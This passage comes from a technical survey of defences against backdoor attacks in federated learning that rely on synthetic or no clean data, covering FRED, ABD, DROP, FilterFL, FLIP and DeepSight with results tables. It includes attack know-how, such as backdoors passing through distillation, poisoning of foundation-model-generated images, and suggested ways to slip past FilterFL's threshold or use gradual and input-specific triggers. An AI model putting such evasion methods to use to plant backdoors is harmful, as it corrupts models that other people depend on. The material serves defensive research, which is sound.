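Chen and colleagues tested synthetic images with I-BAU, which uses images to search for the perturbations it trains the model to resist. Even when a stronger generator produced traffic signs that looked almost perfect, the average ASR after removal was still more than ten times as high as with real images.

They identified two causes. The model's predictions on synthetic images change under very small perturbations, so I-BAU can find one of these perturbations instead of the trigger and train against the wrong pattern. Synthetic images also produce larger gradients than the real training images, which the model already fits well, so fine-tuning on synthetic images changes the model more and lowers its accuracy.

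FRED adds a loss for each problem:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dp}} = -\cos\big(f_w(G(z)),\, f_w(G(z)+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{mp}} = \big\lVert \nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(G(z)), y)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The first is low when a perturbation $\delta$ barely changes the logits, and the second when the image would barely change the model in fine-tuning. FRED searches for the most damaging $\delta$ while it creates the images:

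1. It draws random inputs $z$ for a batch of 40 images of one class and sets $\delta$ to zero.
2. It makes a temporary update to $z$ that stabilises the images against the current $\delta$.
3. It changes $\delta$ to disrupt the model's predictions on these images as much as possible.
4. It returns to the original $z$ and updates it with all the losses, using the new $\delta$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 4,500 times, then moves on to the next class.

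Most of the loss weights are fixed, but Chen and colleagues chose the weight of $\mathcal L_{\text{mp}}$ for each task by looking for the lowest total loss, which does not require clean data.

They tested FRED on traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10 and PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces. I-BAU received the same number of images whether real or synthetic, 40 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other two. The table averages their results over eight attacks on GTSRB, nine on CIFAR-10 and three on PubFig. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR.

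| Images given to I-BAU | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% / 100% | 92% / 97% | 92% / 100% |
| Real task images | 97% / 5% | 85% / 7% | 86% / 17% |
| FRED | 93% / 7% | 81% / 6% | 82% / 20% |
| GMI | 88% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 80% / 33% |
| Inversion of pixels | 63% / 26% | 46% / 25% | 14% / 34% |
| Public images used to train the GAN | 63% / 32% | 48% / 16% | 5% / 3% |

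FRED's average ASR is within about three points of the result with real images, and its accuracy is about four points lower. Some individual results are weaker. Against Blend on GTSRB, for example, the ASR was 22% with FRED and 8% with real images. The last row also shows that using public images for inversion works much better than giving them directly to I-BAU with labels from the suspect model.

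However, the real images are a fairly weak comparison, because there were only 400 of them for CIFAR-10, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 85%. I-BAU lost far less accuracy with the 2,500 images in Pang and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different models and attacks. FRED could also generate more images, but in a test on GTSRB its results stopped improving above 20 images per class.

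FRED's images also worked with Neural Cleanse. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 14.9% with FRED's images and 16.4% with real images. Neither kind of image helped much against the Smooth attack, whose ASR stayed above 40%, so the removal method seems to be the main limitation there.

The defence needs a GAN trained on related real images, though Chen and colleagues describe it as free of in-distribution data. They trained the GAN on Chinese traffic signs in place of the German ones in GTSRB, and on another set of celebrity faces in place of PubFig. The choice of training images affects how well the defence works. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 5% with a GAN trained on STL-10 and 2% with Tiny-ImageNet, but 24% with Caltech-256, a smaller collection.

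A few real images can also help. For the same attack, one clean image per class gave an accuracy of 52% and an ASR of 18%. Adding 20 FRED images per class raised accuracy to 85% and lowered the ASR to 1%. A server operator could probably commission ten clean images even where a full validation set would be impractical.

All these results come from single models with ordinary data poisoning. Chen and colleagues did not test FRED on a federated model or against an attacker who could respond to the defence.

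### Can synthetic images contain the trigger?

If inversion adds a trigger to images of the attacker's class, retraining on them strengthens the backdoor. Chen and colleagues checked FRED's traffic signs for triggers with a classifier that had detected them perfectly in held-out images, and it detected none. It still detected none when they optimised the images to resemble triggered ones. When half of the GAN's training images contained triggers, the classifier detected them in only 2% of the GAN's output.

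They also offer a proof that a GAN in equilibrium with its discriminator cannot generate backdoored images, but it has little practical force. For a generator with $p$ random inputs, it only rules out such images if the GAN is within

$$\varepsilon < \frac12(1-q')\Big(\frac{1}{L\sqrt2}\Big)^{p}\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

of equilibrium. Here $L$ limits how quickly the output changes with $z$, $B$ is the length of $z$ beyond which the images become meaningless, $q'$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With $p=100$, $L=1$ and $B=10$, which is a typical length for 100 standard normal numbers, $\varepsilon$ is at most about $3\times10^{-102}$. No real GAN comes that close to equilibrium.

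The proof also assumes that backdoored images are clearly separate from clean ones. This may not hold for photographs of green cars, the trigger in one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacks, because they are ordinary images that a GAN could well generate. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, but only for artificial triggers like the ones tested.

### Distillation from a poisoned teacher

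Without a pretrained GAN to keep the images natural, the risk is much greater. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers with different backdoors and distilled each into a new, smaller student network. Unlike the student in FedDF, these students started without a backdoor.

The experiments used three sources of images. ZSKT and CMI synthesise images on which teacher and student disagree, and the third method takes patches from one large photograph. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten backdoors passed to the student with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. Distillation on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images did not transfer the backdoors in this way.

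A small example shows why searching for disagreement between teacher and student tends to produce triggers. Suppose that on an ordinary image the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the KL divergence is 0.04. Adding the trigger changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99 but leaves the clean student's unchanged, which raises the divergence to 1.54. Training a generator to maximise disagreement therefore strongly favours images with something like the trigger, and the student then learns the teacher's answer to them.

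FedFTG starts from a global model that may already have the backdoor, so this effect could be weaker there. But if the global model does have the backdoor, the student doesn't need the synthetic images to acquire it.

The teacher plays no part in making the photograph patches, but a new student trained on these public images still learned the backdoors, with an ASR of 99.6% for a BadNets grid and 100% for Trojan WM, a watermark spread over the image. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's soft predictions can carry the backdoor even on images without the trigger. They also suggest that random patterns in some augmented patches may resemble Trojan WM.

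Their remedy, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), has two parts. The first, Shuffling Vaccine, looks for suspicious images by randomly reordering channels in the last few layers of the teacher $T$. Ordinary images depend on many channels, so the shuffled teacher $\tilde T$ usually gives a different prediction. A trigger relies on only a few, and its prediction often survives. The score is

$$s(x)=\log \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big),$$

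and a low score is suspicious. ABD discourages a generator from making such images. For existing images, it reduces their weight in distillation.

The second part, Self-Retrospection, acts near the end of training. It searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that strongly changes the student's predictions on many images, then trains the student to ignore it:

$$\min_{w}\max_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_w(x_i)\,\|\,q_w(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

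This is close to I-BAU but uses the student's own predictions instead of labels. The table gives accuracy and then ASR for the student.

| Images | Backdoor | Without ABD | With ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | Trojan WM | 82.7% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 22.5% |
| ZSKT | BadNets grid | 71.9% / 96.9% | 68.3% / 0.7% |
| CMI | Trojan WM | 89.1% / 99.0% | 79.8% / 8.0% |
| CMI | BadNets square | 88.3% / 95.9% | 83.2% / 6.0% |
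| Photo patches | Trojan WM | 82.3% / 100% | 62.3% / 21.8% |
| Photo patches | BadNets grid | 79.8% / 99.6% | 78.2% / 14.5% |

Distillation on clean images gave an ASR of 11.1% for Trojan WM and 4.3% for the grid, so ABD sometimes matches real data but often leaves part of the backdoor in place. CMI's images look better than ZSKT's, but without ABD they transferred Trojan WM at least as well, so image quality seems to help accuracy more than security.

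ABD can also do harm when the backdoor barely transfers to the student. With a deeper teacher, the BadNets grid trigger had an attack success rate of only 4.6% after ZSKT. Adding ABD raised that rate to 10.7% and lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 76.9%. A server without triggered images could not tell whether the backdoor had transferred.

Hong and colleagues used one teacher at a time and left ensembles for future work. If only a few client models have the backdoor, averaging their logits with those of honest clients should weaken its effect on the images. This protection disappears once the global model has the backdoor and passes it on to honest clients.

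### Choosing trustworthy teachers first

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by choosing the teachers before using synthetic data. The server clusters the client models by distance and gives less influence to clients it has repeatedly flagged in earlier rounds. It then cleans the global model by distillation on synthetic images, using the consensus of the clients it considers honest.

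Syros and colleagues tested a backdoor that affects only one class, for example by making the model classify planes as horses, with 20% of clients malicious. The attack's success depended on how clients trained. For example, more passes over the local data often weakened it, while a low learning rate helped it. They therefore chose ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length that gave attack success rates between 85.6% and 96.5% on CIFAR-10 without a defense.

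DROP's average ASR over the ten settings was 1.93%, and none of the seven existing defences worked consistently across them. FLTrust was inconsistent even though it has clean data, because the malicious updates differed too little from the expected ones. DROP's result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the synthetic images contribute. The result is also for IID data, and Syros and colleagues found that stealthy attacks remained difficult to stop on non-IID data.

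### Images from a foundation model

A server can get data from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, instead of depending on the client models. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) builds a server dataset using multimodal language models. Its method, CLIP-Fed, filters client models before averaging, then purifies the global model by distillation guided by CLIP, a model that links images and text. The study reports better protection than existing methods when client data are very uneven.

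Using synthetic data makes its supplier a possible target. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, consider an attacker who can add instructions to the server's requests to a foundation model. In their tests, GPT-4 wrote prompts for the image generator DALL-E, which produced 10,000 images for each dataset. Bi and Li then added a BadNets trigger to 20% of the images in every class except the attacker's target class, and relabeled the altered images as the target class.

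The server used these images to combine the client models, then sent the infected global model to all clients. Without a defence, the ASR was between 81.6% and 96.4% across the settings tested. Filters helped little because no client was malicious. With Krum, for example, the ASR was 93.36% on IID CIFAR-10 data.

Bi and Li do not fully explain how wrong labels infect a model through distillation, which ignores labels. A clean teacher would normally give a triggered image its true class. The images may also have been used for pretraining, which Bi and Li mention as another route for such attacks. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) shows that an attacker does not need wrong labels if they choose triggered and altered images that a clean teacher already assigns to the target class. The student then learns the backdoor even though the teacher does not have it.

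Bi and Li's defence assumes that triggers cause unusually large activations. It gives each activation in a layer an upper bound. If $v$ is the vector of activations in layer $l$ and $z_l$ the vector of bounds, the layer passes on

$$\tau_l(v)=\min(v, z_l),$$

taking the minimum separately for each entry. With a bound of 6 for all three entries, activations of 2, 5 and 40 become 2, 5 and 6. The server chooses the bounds by minimising

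$$\sum_{x\in D_{\text{syn}}}\big\lVert \bar f(x)-f(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_l\lVert z_l\rVert_2 ,$$

where $f$ and $\bar f$ give the logits without and with the bounds, and $D_{\text{syn}}$ is the set of synthetic images. The first term preserves the model's behaviour and the second lowers the bounds. If accuracy on the synthetic images drops by less than a chosen limit, the server raises $\lambda$ to tighten the bounds. Otherwise it lowers it.

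The bounds do not change the model's parameters. To keep malicious clients from adapting to the bounds, clients receive the model without them until training ends. The backdoor can therefore remain in the model throughout training, and anyone who later removes the bounds could make it work again.

The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 with ten clients. In the attacks from clients, two of the ten were malicious. The non-IID data have a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1.

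| Attack | Client data | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned synthetic images | IID | 92.67% | 4.68% | 3.14 points |
| Poisoned synthetic images | Non-IID | 90.43% | 19.15% | 0.16 points |
| BadNets from clients | IID | 96.50% | 29.25% | 3.50 points |
| BadNets from clients | Non-IID | 60.38% | 30.08% | 0.69 points |
| Blend from clients | IID | 90.04% | 41.27% | 6.80 points |
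| Blend from clients | Non-IID | 92.36% | 37.36% | 1.43 points |
| SIG from clients | IID | 85.42% | 22.43% | 6.36 points |
| SIG from clients | Non-IID | 73.52% | 36.34% | 2.14 points |

The defence works fairly well when the backdoor comes from poisoned synthetic images, but leaves much of the backdoor in place when it comes from clients. This is somewhat surprising, because one might expect the bounds to work better when the synthetic images are clean. Poisoned images contain the trigger, so the loss partly favours bounds that preserve the model's response to it.

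The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation because Bi and Li tested client models on each client's own data, which is an easier test when a client has only a few classes. This probably explains why accuracy without the defence was 94.33% on non-IID data and only 81.56% on IID data. Wehbi and colleagues add that poor synthetic images can make bounds of this kind too strict or leave the backdoor in place.

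Cleaning the synthetic images before use may not be enough either. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested a backdoor designed for generated training data against DataElixir, which uses diffusion models to remove triggers from images. DataElixir reduced the attack success rate from 98.27% to 78.28% on a CIFAR-10 task and from 72.44% to 51.20% on an ImageNet task. The attack also evaded detection by Neural Cleanse. The experiments were not federated, but a server that trains on purchased or generated images would face the same problem.

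## Reconstructing triggers without data

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by stamping candidate patterns on clean images. FRED's synthetic images can replace the clean ones, but the server needs a pretrained GAN to generate them. Every federated server already has the global model it sent out at the start of the round, and can compare the new average with it. If that model was clean and the new average is not, the difference between them must contain the backdoor.

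*Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter based on this idea. A later version, *FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same basic steps. All the results for FilterFL given here come from the 2023 version. The method is data-free in the strict sense, since the server generates everything it needs from random numbers and the models.

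### Comparing two models instead of using clean images

A server with only one model can synthesise an image that the model confidently assigns to a given class, but it can't tell whether the classification comes from a trigger or from ordinary features of the class. Comparing the old global model with the new average helps to separate the two. If only the new average assigns the image to that class, the image reflects something the model learned from the clients in this round.

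Honest clients' updates also change the model in each round, so the difference contains ordinary learning as well as any backdoor. FilterFL separates the two using two observations. Networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes, and a trigger changes the prediction for almost any image it is added to.

Yang and colleagues trained two versions of an MNIST digit classifier for one more round, one on clean data and the other on data with a trigger for the digit 2. For each digit, they then generated an image from each version that the original classifier did not recognise. Only the poisoned model's image for 2 contained parts of the trigger. When they laid this image over other images, the poisoned model classified all of them as 2. Laying an ordinary handwritten 2 over other digits did not have this effect, so the generated image was working as a trigger and not simply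 as a picture of a 2.

### The three stages of FilterFL

At the end of a round, the server averages all the client models as usual. It treats this average as provisional and compares it with the old global model.

**Extracting new knowledge.** The server trains a generator that receives random numbers and a class label $c$ and produces one image $x_c$ per class. Let $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the two models' class probabilities for image $x$, and $p_{\text{new}}(c\,|\,x)$ the new model's probability for class $c$. The generator minimises

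$$\mathcal L_1=\sum_c\Big[\gamma\,\mathrm{std}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x_c)\big)+(1-\gamma)\big(1-p_{\text{new}}(c\,|\,x_c)\big)\Big].$$

The standard deviation is zero when the old model gives every class the same probability, so this part of the loss favours images that the old model can't classify. The rest favours images that the new model confidently assigns to class $c$. The constant $\gamma$ balances the two.

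Yang and colleagues call this arrangement a conditional generative adversarial network (CGAN), with the old and new models as discriminators. Unlike the discriminator in an ordinary GAN, both are already trained classifiers that stay fixed, so the generator needs no real images.

**Keeping only patterns that redirect other images.** A second generator produces a pattern $\delta_c$ for each class. The server adds $\delta_c$ to the images of all other classes and subtracts it from the image of class $c$. With $x'_k$ for the resulting images, the loss is

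$$\mathcal L_2=\sum_c\Big[\gamma\,\underset{k}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathrm{std}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x'_k)\big)+\lambda\,\underset{k\neq c}{\mathrm{mean}}\big(1-p_{\text{new}}(c\,|\,x_k+\delta_c)\big)+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,p_{\text{new}}(c\,|\,x_c-\delta_c)\Big].$$

The old model's predictions should remain uncertain for all the altered images. The new model should assign an image to class $c$ when the pattern is added, and should no longer assign the image of class $c$ to that class when the pattern is removed. This is the counterpart of the search in Neural Cleanse, but it uses the images from the previous stage instead of clean ones. FilterFL limits the pattern to what the old model has not learned, whereas Neural Cleanse limits the pattern's size.

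**Excluding client models.** The server inputs each pattern by itself, as an image, to each client model. If a model assigns $\delta_c$ to class $c$ with a probability above a threshold $\rho$, the server excludes that model. It then averages the remaining models into the new global model. Yang and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5.

The table uses invented numbers to show the results for two digits at each stage. One malicious client has planted a trigger for the digit 2, and nobody has attacked the digit 9.

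| Step | Digit 2 | Digit 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's probability for the generated image | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| New model's probability for the generated image | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| New model's probability after adding the pattern to other digits | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| New model's probability after subtracting the pattern from the digit's own image | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Honest client's probability for the pattern alone | 0.15 | 0.30 |
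| Malicious client's probability for the pattern alone | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Each probability is for the digit at the top of its column. The new model has learned something about both digits, but only the pattern for 2 can change how other images are classified. The malicious client's model classifies this pattern as a 2 with a probability of 0.97, so the server excludes that client. No client's model gives a probability above 0.5 for the digit 9.

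Without the second stage, the server would show the clients the generated images instead of the patterns. An honest client with many examples of 9 might well give the image for 9 a probability of 0.80, and the server would exclude that client for having unusual data.

### Results of the 2023 tests

Yang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, from which the server selected ten at random each round. By default, ten of the 100 were malicious, so each round included one attacker on average. The malicious clients poisoned half of their local data whenever the server selected them. Training on CIFAR-10 ran for 2,000 rounds. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then ASR.

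| CIFAR-10 client data | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, FilterFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 86.53% / 2.31% | 84.33% / 91.73% | 86.66% / 2.33% |
| α = 1.0 | 86.59% / 2.06% | 85.22% / 88.92% | 86.70% / 2.27% |
| α = 0.5 | 85.52% / 2.51% | 84.92% / 92.80% | 85.46% / 2.48% |
| α = 0.1 | 74.17% / 6.50% | 77.12% / 97.04% | 72.63% / 7.42% |

Yang and colleagues report the ASR of an unattacked model, which makes these results easier to interpret than most. At $\alpha=0.5$, FilterFL's ASR was 2.48%, practically the same as the 2.51% without an attack, so there is no sign that any of the backdoor remained. At $\alpha=0.1$, its ASR was 0.92 points higher than the unattacked model's and its accuracy was 1.54 points lower.

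The seven other defences they tested at $\alpha=0.5$ did much worse. Krum had an ASR of 7.22%, but its accuracy was only 70.66%. The ASR was 78.07% with Multi-Krum and 93.78% with FLAME, slightly higher than without any defence. Some of these gaps may depend on the settings. In the BackFed tests, also with 10% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum limited the ASR of a fixed-patch attack on CIFAR-10 to 12.2%. Dao and colleagues found that several popular defences perform worse in a common benchmark than in the studies that introduced them, which is a reason to test FilterFL independently too.

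The 2023 comparison covers seven defences, none of which uses clean data: Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Robust Learning Rate, added noise and FLAME. In *FilterFL*, Yang and colleagues criticise earlier defences for relying on additional datasets, but the comparison does not directly measure how much such a dataset would help. Including FLTrust would have been the obvious way to test this.

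FilterFL can still work when most clients are malicious, because it tests each client model separately and does not look for a majority. On MNIST at $\alpha=0.5$, the results were as follows:

| Malicious clients | Accuracy, FilterFL | ASR, FilterFL | Lowest ASR among the other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.55% | 0.31% | 0.32% |
| 20% | 98.32% | 0.21% | 0.75% |
| 50% | 94.96% | 0.33% | 95.38% |
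| 80% | 93.82% | 0.85% | 99.80% |

With 80% malicious clients, accuracy was 4.56 points below the unattacked model's 98.38%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of honest clients left to average. A round of ten then contains two honest clients on average. About 9.5% of rounds contain none, and in those rounds even a perfect filter would leave no updates to average.

The result for 80% is impressive, but it comes from the easiest of the four datasets. A malicious majority also makes the trigger easier to find because it has more influence on the new average. A lone attacker's trigger is harder to find because averaging shrinks its contribution to a tenth. FilterFL handled this case on MNIST, where the ASR was 0.30% with exactly one attacker among the ten clients in every round.

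### What the second stage contributes

Yang and colleagues also tested FilterFL on the traffic signs in GTSRB without its second stage, feeding the first generator's images directly to the client models. Each cell again gives accuracy, then ASR.

| GTSRB client data | No defence | FilterFL | FilterFL without the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 96.59% / 99.76% | 96.36% / 0.11% | 85.51% / 0.13% |
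| α = 1.0 | 95.89% / 99.75% | 95.57% / 0.14% | 71.20% / 1.32% |
| α = 0.5 | 95.51% / 99.60% | 95.45% / 0.14% | 94.68% / 41.61% |
| α = 0.1 | 96.24% / 98.79% | 96.04% / 0.48% | 93.31% / 89.69% |

The shortened method fails in two ways. With IID or moderately uneven data, it stops the backdoor but excludes many honest clients, so the model learns more slowly and loses accuracy. With very uneven data, the server excludes fewer clients and accuracy recovers, but the server also accepts malicious clients. At $\alpha=0.1$ the ASR is 89.69%, not far below the rate without a defence.

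These attackers were probably missed because clients with very uneven data add many new ordinary features to the averaged model in each round. The generated image for the attacker's class mixes these features with only a weak version of the trigger, so a malicious model may not recognise it confidently. The second stage recovers the trigger from the mixture, since adding ordinary features to images of other classes changes their predicted class less easily than adding the trigger does.

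### The threshold and the cost of running the generators

FilterFL needs no data once its settings are fixed, but Yang and colleagues chose the threshold by measuring accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10. A server without clean images or the real trigger can't do this. The choice matters most when client data are uneven:

| Threshold ρ | α = 0.5: accuracy / ASR | α = 0.1: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65.34% / 3.63% | 45.63% / 8.31% |
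| 0.3 | 81.89% / 2.57% | 62.45% / 7.66% |
| 0.4 | 85.46% / 2.44% | 72.59% / 7.44% |
| 0.5 | 85.46% / 2.48% | 72.63% / 7.42% |
| 0.6 | 84.58% / 15.87% | 75.45% / 45.52% |
| 0.7 | 84.97% / 62.34% | 76.69% / 91.23% |

Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 work about equally well, but 0.6 lets much of the backdoor through. At $\alpha=0.1$, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 increases accuracy by almost three points but also raises the ASR sixfold. A server that had a clean test set and tuned the threshold for accuracy alone would therefore make the defence worse. The low ASRs on the other three datasets are some evidence that 0.5 is a reasonable choice for new tasks, but a different network or a task with fewer classes could need another value.

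An attacker might also be able to exploit the threshold to get past the filter. A backdoor succeeds when the attacker's class is the most likely one, and with ten classes, the most likely class can have a probability well below 0.5. A malicious model that responded to the trigger with only moderate confidence might therefore pass the test and still contribute to a working backdoor. None of the attacks in the 2023 tests was designed to evade FilterFL.

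The generators also need enough training. On CIFAR-100 at $\alpha=0.1$, the ASR was 87.60% after two passes, 3.88% after five and 0.60% after ten, with no further benefit beyond ten. Ten passes took 3.9 seconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 1.1 seconds for FLAME and 1.3 seconds for one client's normal training. If every round takes this long, the generator training adds about two hours over the experiment's 2,000 rounds.

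*Backdoor Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Zaid, 2026) argues that training two CGANs in every round takes too much computation for FilterFL to be practical in long or large-scale training. The number of classes is probably the bigger concern, because the second stage combines every pattern with every generated image. Each pass covers 100 combinations for ten classes, 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

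### When the previous global model is not clean

The first stage assumes that the old global model has no backdoor, which Yang and colleagues justify by assuming that the defence worked in all earlier rounds. This is reasonable if the server starts from random parameters and runs FilterFL from the beginning. The assumption fails if the server adds the filter to a federation already under attack or starts from a pretrained model with a backdoor.

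Suppose the old model already assigns triggered images to the attacker's class. The trigger is then no longer new, and the loss discourages the generator from producing it. With ten classes and $\gamma=0.5$, the contribution of one image to the first loss would be:

| Generated image | Old model's top probability | New model's probability for the class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that only the new model knows | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.045 |
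| Trigger that both models know | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.180 |
| Image that neither model recognises | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.450 |

The calculation spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. A trigger that both models respond to has four times the loss of a new one, so minimising the loss would favour any image that shows ordinary progress in this round. But this old trigger still has a lower loss than an image that neither model responds to, so the generator might produce it if it finds nothing lower.

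Excluding clients whose models respond to the reconstructed trigger would not help the server much. Honest clients start from the infected model and usually keep its backdoor, so the server would exclude most of them along with the malicious ones. If the generator fails to reconstruct the trigger, the server accepts every client and the backdoor stays.

FilterFL therefore can't remove a backdoor from a model that already has one. Accepting one malicious model can also make later mistakes more likely, because that model becomes part of the reference for the next round. An attacker could add a backdoor gradually, changing the model too little in each round for the generators to find anything. A backdoor could also get through if two attackers used different triggers for the same class, since the server generates only one pattern per class. The 2023 tests included neither case.

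A server that suspects its current model has a backdoor could go back to a version from before the attack, if it has one. Otherwise it needs a method that works without one. FreeEagle, for instance, inspects a single model without data. SCRUB-FL, by Wehbi and colleagues, can repair an infected model but requires labelled clean images.

### FLIP: searching for triggers on the clients

FLIP does not need a clean previous model, because honest clients use their own images to search for triggers and train against any they find. This may weaken a backdoor already in the global model, although malicious clients may put it back in every round.

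Searching for a pattern between every ordered pair of classes would be slow on a phone, since even ten classes have 90 such pairs. To reduce the work, Zhang and colleagues first run one search per target class, ten in all, and record how much the loss changes for images of each other class. These changes give a rough estimate of how hard it is to turn one class into another. The client then concentrates on the pairs that are far apart by this estimate, where Zhang and colleagues expect training to improve the model most. When the server selects the client again, the client reuses the stored estimates and can spend more time on training.

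FLIP's server needs no data and treats all clients alike. It only averages their models, so FLIP could in principle work with secure aggregation. FilterFL could not do so, because its last stage tests every client model separately.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that FLIP reduces the ASR if the patterns the clients find are close enough to the real trigger. The proof is for a model with a single layer of weights, and clients can't check whether their patterns are close enough because they don't know the trigger. The experiments with deeper networks are more informative. Zhang and colleagues report that FLIP remained effective in these experiments even against an attacker who knew about the defence.

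FilterFL's ASRs of 0.14% to 7.42% are much lower than FLIP's, which are about 15%, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used a harsher schedule, in which attackers could take part in every round after the model had converged. Part of FLIP's protection also comes from rejecting low-confidence inputs, some of which may be ordinary. The choice between the methods depends more on whether the clients or the server can do the work. FLIP needs honest clients with enough images and computing power. FilterFL requires no extra work from clients, but it fails if the old global model is infected.

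### Triggers that no single pattern can imitate

Both methods search for a pattern that works on many images. Yang and colleagues tested FilterFL against a fixed trigger, planted either repeatedly or in a single late attack, and against DBA and Neurotoxin. It kept the attack success rate at or below 2.48% on CIFAR-10 and 0.52% on GTSRB against all of them. They conclude that FilterFL can stop almost all existing types of backdoor, but the tests don't support so broad a claim because every attack used a fixed pattern.

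Adding a pattern imitates a patch well on MNIST, where most of the background is black. On a colour photograph, addition gives a slightly different image because a patch replaces the pixels underneath, but the results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB suggest that this difference matters little.

It matters more for a trigger that moves pixels, such as the warping in WaNet. For example, if a trigger shifts a row of three pixels one place to the right, (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), which is the same as adding (−1, 1, 0). But (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1), which requires adding (0, −1, 1), so no single added pattern produces both changes. A backdoor that responds to green cars has no added pattern at all. The model may also take longer to learn it than to learn a patch, which could weaken the assumption that triggers are easy to learn.

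Input-specific triggers cause the same difficulty for FLIP. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack that makes a different, barely visible change to each image, and reports an ASR above 98% across eight defences and four datasets. In its experiments, FLIP removes backdoors with patch triggers but not the backdoor from this attack. Zhang and colleagues had limited FLIP to fixed patches and left input-specific triggers to future work.

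FilterFL would probably struggle with such triggers too, since its second stage looks for one pattern per class that redirects images from all other classes to that class. But it might still work, because a model trained on many slightly different triggers may respond to a pattern they share, and FilterFL would only need to find that pattern, not the attacker's actual triggers.

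## Inspecting models with generated or unrelated inputs

FilterFL tests each client model with a reconstructed trigger. A server can instead give all the client models the same arbitrary inputs, such as random noise. The outputs are meaningless as classifications, but every client started the round from the same global model, so differences between the outputs come from what the clients trained on.

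Uneven client data are the main difficulty. A client that has only pictures of ships can produce a model that classifies almost any input as "ship", much like the model of an attacker whose target class is "ship".

### DeepSight: estimating which labels a client trained on

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that an attacker needs many training examples with the target label, because averaging would otherwise dilute the backdoor. In its word-prediction example, five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 make up half of a malicious client's labels.

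Training on a label slightly raises the probability of that class for every input, even noise. The server therefore feeds $M = 20{,}000$ random inputs to the global model and to each client model. For client $k$ and class $i$, it averages the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{DDif}_{k,i}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p_k(i\,|\,x_m)}{p_t(i\,|\,x_m)},$$

where $p_t$ belongs to the global model. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the client trained on many examples of class $i$.

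A second measurement needs no inputs. Each class has its own neuron in the output layer, and frequent labels change their neurons most. If $E_{k,i}$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights and bias of neuron $i$, the server computes

$$C_{k,i}=\frac{E_{k,i}^2}{\sum_j E_{k,j}^2}.$$

An attacker who scales an update multiplies every $E_{k,i}$ by the same factor. The factor cancels, so model replacement does not hide the mix of labels.

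The server then decides which clients to accept:

1. For each client, it counts the classes whose $C_{k,i}$ exceeds a threshold. With $P$ classes, the threshold is the client's highest value multiplied by 0.01 or $1/P$, whichever is larger.
2. It marks a client as suspicious if this count is at most half the median count.
3. It clusters the clients by their probability ratios, by their values of $C_{k,i}$ and by the cosine distances between their changes to the output biases, then combines the results.
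4. It excludes every cluster in which the share of suspicious clients reaches a limit $\tau$. The tests in *Venomancer* used $\tau = 1/3$.
5. It limits the size of the remaining updates and averages them.

The random inputs therefore only help to group the clients. The changes to the output layer are what make a client suspicious.

Rieger and colleagues argue that heavy poisoning concentrates the labels on one class, which the filter can detect, while light poisoning produces a weak backdoor that the attacker can't scale up because the size of updates is limited.

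### A client with only ships

Suppose a classifier has four classes (cat, dog, ship and truck) and gives each a probability of 0.25 on every random input. Clients A, B and C have mixed images. Client D is honest but has only ships. Client E is malicious, and many of its images have a trigger and the label "ship". The numbers are invented, and each list follows the order of the classes.

| Client | Average probabilities on random inputs | Ratios to the global model | Output-layer changes $E$ | Classes above the threshold |
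|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04, 0.96, 1.00, 1.00 | 8, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |
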